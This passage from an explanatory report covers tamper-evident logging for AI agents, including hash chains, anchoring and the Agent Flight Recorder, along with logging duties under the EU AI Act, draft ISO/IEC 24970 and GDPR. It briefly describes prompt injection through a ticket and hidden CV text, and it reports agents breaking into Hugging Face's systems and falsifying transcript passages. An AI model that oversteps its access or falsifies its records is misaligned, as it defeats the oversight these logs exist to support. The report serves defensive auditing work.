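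Signatures also don't prevent someone from deleting the end of the log. If entry 3 is deleted, the first two entries are still correctly linked and signed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports this problem in a test of its own signed log. The test detected altered entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

An outside anchor solves both problems. Once entry 3 is complete, the company copies the entry's hash, e95b, to a place the attacker can't change, such as locked storage or another organisation's public log. If the log later ends in 0b64 or 7c20, someone has altered or shortened it.

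| What happens to the log | Hash chain only | Chain and signatures | Chain, signatures and an anchor after entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits entry 2 and recalculates the rest, without the secret key | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Someone steals the secret key and rewrites the log | Missed | Missed | Detected |
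| The agent's software writes a false entry 2 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The four-level scale does not include an anchor, although an anchor is the only one of these measures that still works if the key is stolen. A company could therefore reach the top level and still be unable to detect that its own administrator had rewritten the log.

Tamper protection only works from the time a company turns it on. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log cannot show whether someone changed it before the signature.

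A chained log can delete personal data and remain verifiable. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content of each entry and calculates the chain from a hash of that content. When the retention period ends, the service erases the encrypted content but keeps the hashes, so the chain can still be verified. The retailer would still have proof that the query took place but, as with any log reduced to hashes, could no longer work out whom to warn.

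### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these techniques with a record designed for agents. Each event has eight fields:

- the tool call that the model proposed
- the rules that the software checked, and the results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects, including the result or error
- the sources that the agent had used, with their hashes
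- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- any other agent that had delegated the task, and with what authority

This list covers most of what the retailer's investigator wanted to know. The field for sources would connect the email to the ticket, and the separate fields for the proposed call and the actual command would show any difference between them. But the list has no obvious place for the employee who started the run, unless that employee also approved an action. The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design, partly because the reasoning may be private and model providers may forbid customers to log it.

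The recorder links events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, which held 100 events in most of the tests. It hashes the events in each batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. A company can prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying only about seven other hashes.

The recorder then links the batches. If *Mₜ* is the root of batch *t*, and *H* is the hash function, the value that it publishes is

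*Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ₋₁*),

where ‖ means that the two values are joined together. Removing a whole batch would break the link to the next one.

It publishes *Rₜ* on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single company can rewrite it. The ledger receives only hashes. The company keeps the content of each event, encrypted under a separate key for that event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can get the keys for those three. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, the court can read everything in it.

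#### Overhead and cost

In tests on simulated events, recording each event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more because the software was preparing a blockchain transaction, which a real system could do in the background. Five runs by a real coding agent showed a similar pattern, but they contained only 38 events.

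The simulated events were small, but in the retailer's run the query result alone would be about 40 KB, so the content would take far more storage than the data protecting it.

The price of anchoring depends mostly on the choice of blockchain. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and estimated the price for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
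|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At 100 events per anchor, anchoring the retailer's 40,000 daily tool calls would cost about 92 cents a day on the cheaper network. The retailer would publish an anchor about every three and a half minutes on average. An attacker who took over the machine could still alter anything it had recorded since the last anchor.

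#### Tampering and searching

The researchers altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions to see which changes the recorder would detect. With the hash chain alone, it detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions, missing only those at the last event, which has no later event to expose the change. The paper reports this as 90%, but that isn't the probability of detecting a change, because a random edit would almost never hit the last of 10,000 events and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it.

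Adding the Merkle trees raised detection of edits and deletions to all ten positions. This holds only for complete batches, because an event in an unfinished batch has no root to check it against.

Neither the chain nor the trees detected a fork, in which someone creates a second, internally consistent version of events. With anchoring, the recorder detected it every time, because the false version's hashes differed from the published ones.

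Structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for rule checks returned 79 events, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the proper field returned just that event. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the attack and the searches, and they compared the recorder with a plain text log, so a mature commercial product might have done much better than their baseline.

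"Auditable Agents" does not test the blockchain against simpler anchors. It says that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for a company's internal audits. Companies that already work together can agree on an independent timestamping service or a shared log. The blockchain is most useful in disputes between organisations that never made such an agreement. That is likely to be the case when one company's agents unexpectedly break into another's systems, as happened with OpenAI and Hugging Face.

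### An entry that was false from the start

Suppose an attacker has taken control of the support agent's software. The agent queries the entire customer table, but the software sends the recorder an entry showing a query for only the northern region. The recorder hashes the entry, adds it to a batch, and publishes the root. A year later, an auditor correctly finds that the entry is authentic and unaltered, even though it was false when the software wrote it.

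Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can trust new entries once an attacker fully controls the machine. Their system also doesn't try to guarantee that every action reaches the recorder, so an agent's software could leave out the query.

The measures in *Auditable Agents* would not reveal the false entry either. The action counts toward coverage because it was recorded. Its fields count toward fidelity because they are present, and they are enough to decide whether the rules were followed. The log could score perfectly on all three measures, have valid signatures, and still lead to the wrong verdict.

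This is a practical concern, since agents falsified passages in some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. As a possible defence, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make the gateway harder to alter or bypass, though the hardware and its keys might have weaknesses too.

The more common defence is a second capture point, here the database's own log, which would show a query for every region. The anchor then helps in a different way, by proving that the false entry already existed that morning. Whoever wrote the entry did so before knowing what the database log would show, and can't quietly change it to match.

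## Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The retailer has so far been free to decide how much its support agent logs. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will make logging compulsory for some other agents, but only those it classes as high-risk systems. The first of these logging rules start to apply in December 2027. Even then, a company could probably comply with a fairly coarse log.

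### Which agents are high-risk

Whether the Act's logging duties for high-risk systems apply depends mostly on two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. An Annex III system can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

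Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on whether it is an agent or runs on a cloud platform. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The retailer's agent answers complaints about parcels, which is on neither list. If the retailer used the agent to rank job applicants, it would almost certainly be high-risk, even with the same model, platform and console.

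The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Its logging duties would therefore probably not have covered most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, though legislators are unlikely to have had an attack on another company's servers in mind when they wrote the exemption.

### Dates after the Omnibus

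The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date. It postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model or add tools, and either could count as a significant change, so it is unclear how much this exemption will help them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

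### What Article 12 requires

Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations that may make the system a risk or lead to a substantial modification of it
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
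- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation

The article sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other system, the article doesn't mention tool arguments, results, approvals or delegation.

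Suppose a recruitment agent reads 300 CVs and ranks one applicant first because hidden text in that applicant's CV told it to. A coarse log shows that the agent opened 300 files, called a scoring tool and returned a ranking without an error. Does this log meet the EU AI Act's logging requirements?

The provider can reasonably argue that the log complies with Article 12. The article requires systems to record events, which the log does, and requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". Legislators required particular fields, including the names of the people who check a result, for only one biometric use, which supports the argument that other systems need not log them.

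The counterargument starts from the three purposes. Manipulated CVs are an obvious risk for a recruitment agent, and nobody could identify that risk from a log that omits what the agent read. *Auditable Agents* would call a rule against such manipulation undecidable on this record, meaning that the log can't show whether the rule was broken. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are "conformance-insufficient" when people and AI systems share high-risk work. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and poor oversight, which such logs don't capture.

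That paper makes a better case for what companies should log than for what Article 12 obliges them to log. Article 12 is worded loosely enough that a coarse log could comply, at least until a regulator or court interprets it more strictly. But the argument from the article's three purposes is strong where a foreseeable harm depends on one field, such as the recipient of an email. A provider that leaves out that field takes a legal risk.

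The phrase "technically allow" creates another gap, because a system can allow detailed logging but leave it off by default. A provider can largely close this gap by stating in the instructions for use which logs to switch on, since deployers have to follow those instructions.

### The standard on AI system logging

A technical standard could settle some of this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging in AI systems generally and went to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests but doesn't confirm publication that year. The same page lists the European version as a final draft, and a catalogue entry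 gives 14 June 2027 as its planned publication date, less than six months before the first duties apply.

Following the international standard may not be enough on its own. Smith explains that the presumption of conformity comes from the mapping to the Act in European standards. Under this presumption, authorities assume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirement. For logging, the European standard is EN 18229-1, which refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and was still open for comment in June.

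The 2025 draft requires each company to choose which events its system logs, according to risk. The company must also be able to link events where this is necessary to manage risk and technically feasible. Possible sources of events include messages between the system and its components, which would cover tool calls.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the fields the draft calls for. Most concern errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The rest provide context, such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Nothing failed in the recruitment example, so the error fields would be empty and the log would contain little more than times and identifiers.

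The draft's documentation rules may help an investigator more. The provider must explain and justify how it chose the events to log, any limits it set for privacy, and what happens when log storage fills up. An investigator who finds no record of a tool's arguments could then check whether the provider chose to omit them or the logging failed. Customers had no such explanation for the events missing from Microsoft's log.

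### A more detailed list from Singapore

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is much more specific than Article 12, but nobody has to follow it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it after a meeting in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents divides the work of logging in three:

- Developers build logs that capture inputs, tool invocations, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces include plans that the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.
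- Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering, and set up alerts.
- Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the records coherent across agents and companies.

| Detail | Article 12 | Draft ISO/IEC 24970 | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their arguments | Not mentioned | Exchanges with components are a possible source | Listed |
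| Results | Not mentioned, except some biometric data | Outputs are possible content | Listed |
| Human approvals | Only for checks of biometric results | Human oversight can trigger an entry | Not on the logging list; human oversight is a separate principle |
| Delegation | Not mentioned | Handoffs between AI systems are a possible source | Mostly under a separate principle on identity |
| What influenced a decision | Not mentioned | Use of outside data is a possible source | Listed, as part of the reasoning traces |

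If the logs followed the Singapore list, the investigator in the recruitment case would have the CV's hidden text, the arguments to the scoring tool, and perhaps some reasoning that connects them. But a company that rents its model may be unable to record the reasoning.

Article 12 requires automatic logs, but it doesn't mention tamper evidence, and its wording falls well short of guaranteeing that the logs can be used to reconstruct a system's decisions. Bengio and colleagues therefore overstate the EU's requirements when they claim that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and "comprehensive enough to reconstruct an autonomous system's decision chain".

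### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26 gives deployers a matching duty. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Microsoft keeps some AI records for 180 days, which is slightly less than six calendar months.

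Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. Suppose a software company sells the recruitment agent, runs it in its own account on a cloud platform, and supplies it to the retailer:

| Company | Role under the Act | Logs it probably controls |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Provider | The agent's traces and transcripts |
| Retailer | Deployer | Records in its own recruitment system, including its staff's decisions |
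| Cloud platform | Supplier to the provider | The platform's internal service logs |

The retailer may control almost none of the logs that would explain a ranking, and its duty to keep them would then have little effect. Hosting the agent does not by itself give the platform a six-month duty to keep logs. Neither article makes anyone responsible for joining the three sets of records. The Singapore Consensus gives that job to whoever runs the orchestration layer.

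Contracts have to fill this gap. Article 25(4) already requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to have a written agreement covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the Omnibus, breaches of this rule can lead to a fine. The retailer should separately negotiate a right to export the agent's logs, since applicants will complain to the retailer.

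If the retailer builds the recruitment agent itself, it becomes both provider and deployer, because a company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use counts as a provider. Article 25 also treats the retailer as the provider if it repurposes a general agent for recruitment. If the cloud company sells a ready-made recruitment agent under its own name, the cloud company is the provider.

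### Reporting a serious incident

Logs also help a provider meet its duty to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a recruitment agent unlawfully rejects older applicants, that could be such a breach.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

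A poor log doesn't extend these deadlines. The provider can send an incomplete report first and a full one later, but it must investigate without delay. If the retailer notices the problem on Monday and needs a week to find its records, a cautious provider would count the deadline from Monday.

The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, that could mean changing its instructions, clearing its memory or replacing its model. The provider should save a copy of all three first, since the log may not contain them.

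The practical start date of the duty to report serious incidents, set out in Article 73, is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date, and the Omnibus postponed the sections on high-risk systems but not Article 73. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and the Act does not apply to older systems unless their design changes significantly after the new dates. The reporting duty therefore probably has little effect before December 2027.

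### The duty to limit personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits the logging of personal data. A company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The amended AI Act confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, so a company cannot use Article 12's logging requirement to justify storing everything.

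A company with a high-risk system can at least cite the six-month rule as a legal reason to keep logs. The retailer has no such rule for its support agent, so it would probably have to show that it has a legitimate interest in investigating incidents and that this interest outweighs the interests of the people in the logs. That is easier to argue for a few weeks of transcripts than for several years, especially as the 400 customers in this case never contacted the agent.

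The GDPR also gives companies reasons to log. A company has to secure personal data and report any breach to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The report must give the approximate number of people affected if possible. If the risk is high, the company must usually tell those people as well, so it needs a record of who they are.

### Compromises and their costs

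| Compromise | What it protects | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Store text separately from the trace | Engineers can fix faults without seeing customers' details | Another join, which fails if the reference breaks or one store deletes first |
| Restrict access to the text | Fewer staff can read or copy it | Time spent getting permission, when a report may be due in two days |
| Redact personal details | A stolen log reveals less | The redacted value may be the one that links two events |
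| Delete the text sooner | A thief finds fewer transcripts | No text remains if the incident comes to light too late |

Redaction can remove evidence that an investigator needs. If a filter replaced every email address with "[EMAIL]", the investigator could no longer match the address in the malicious ticket to the one in the email call. The retailer's software could instead replace each address with a token computed using a secret key. The same address would always produce the same token, so the investigator could still match the two records. The data would still be personal data under the GDPR, and the investigator would need the key to test a suspected address.

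At 10,000 tickets a day, keeping transcripts for 30 days instead of six months would reduce the number at risk from about 1.8 million to about 300,000. Thirty days would have been enough here, because complaints began after a week. The retailer would also need a way to pause deletion as soon as it suspected an incident. Deleting transcripts after 30 days is legally riskier for a high-risk agent, because they might count as part of the logs that the company must keep for six months.

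It may be better to choose more carefully which fields to log. For the customer query, the log could keep the region, the number of rows and the 400 customer numbers, and leave out names, phone numbers and addresses. This would take a small fraction of the space and reveal little to a thief without the customer table. The retailer could still warn the right 400 people, though if a customer had since changed her phone number, the retailer might not know which number the stranger had.
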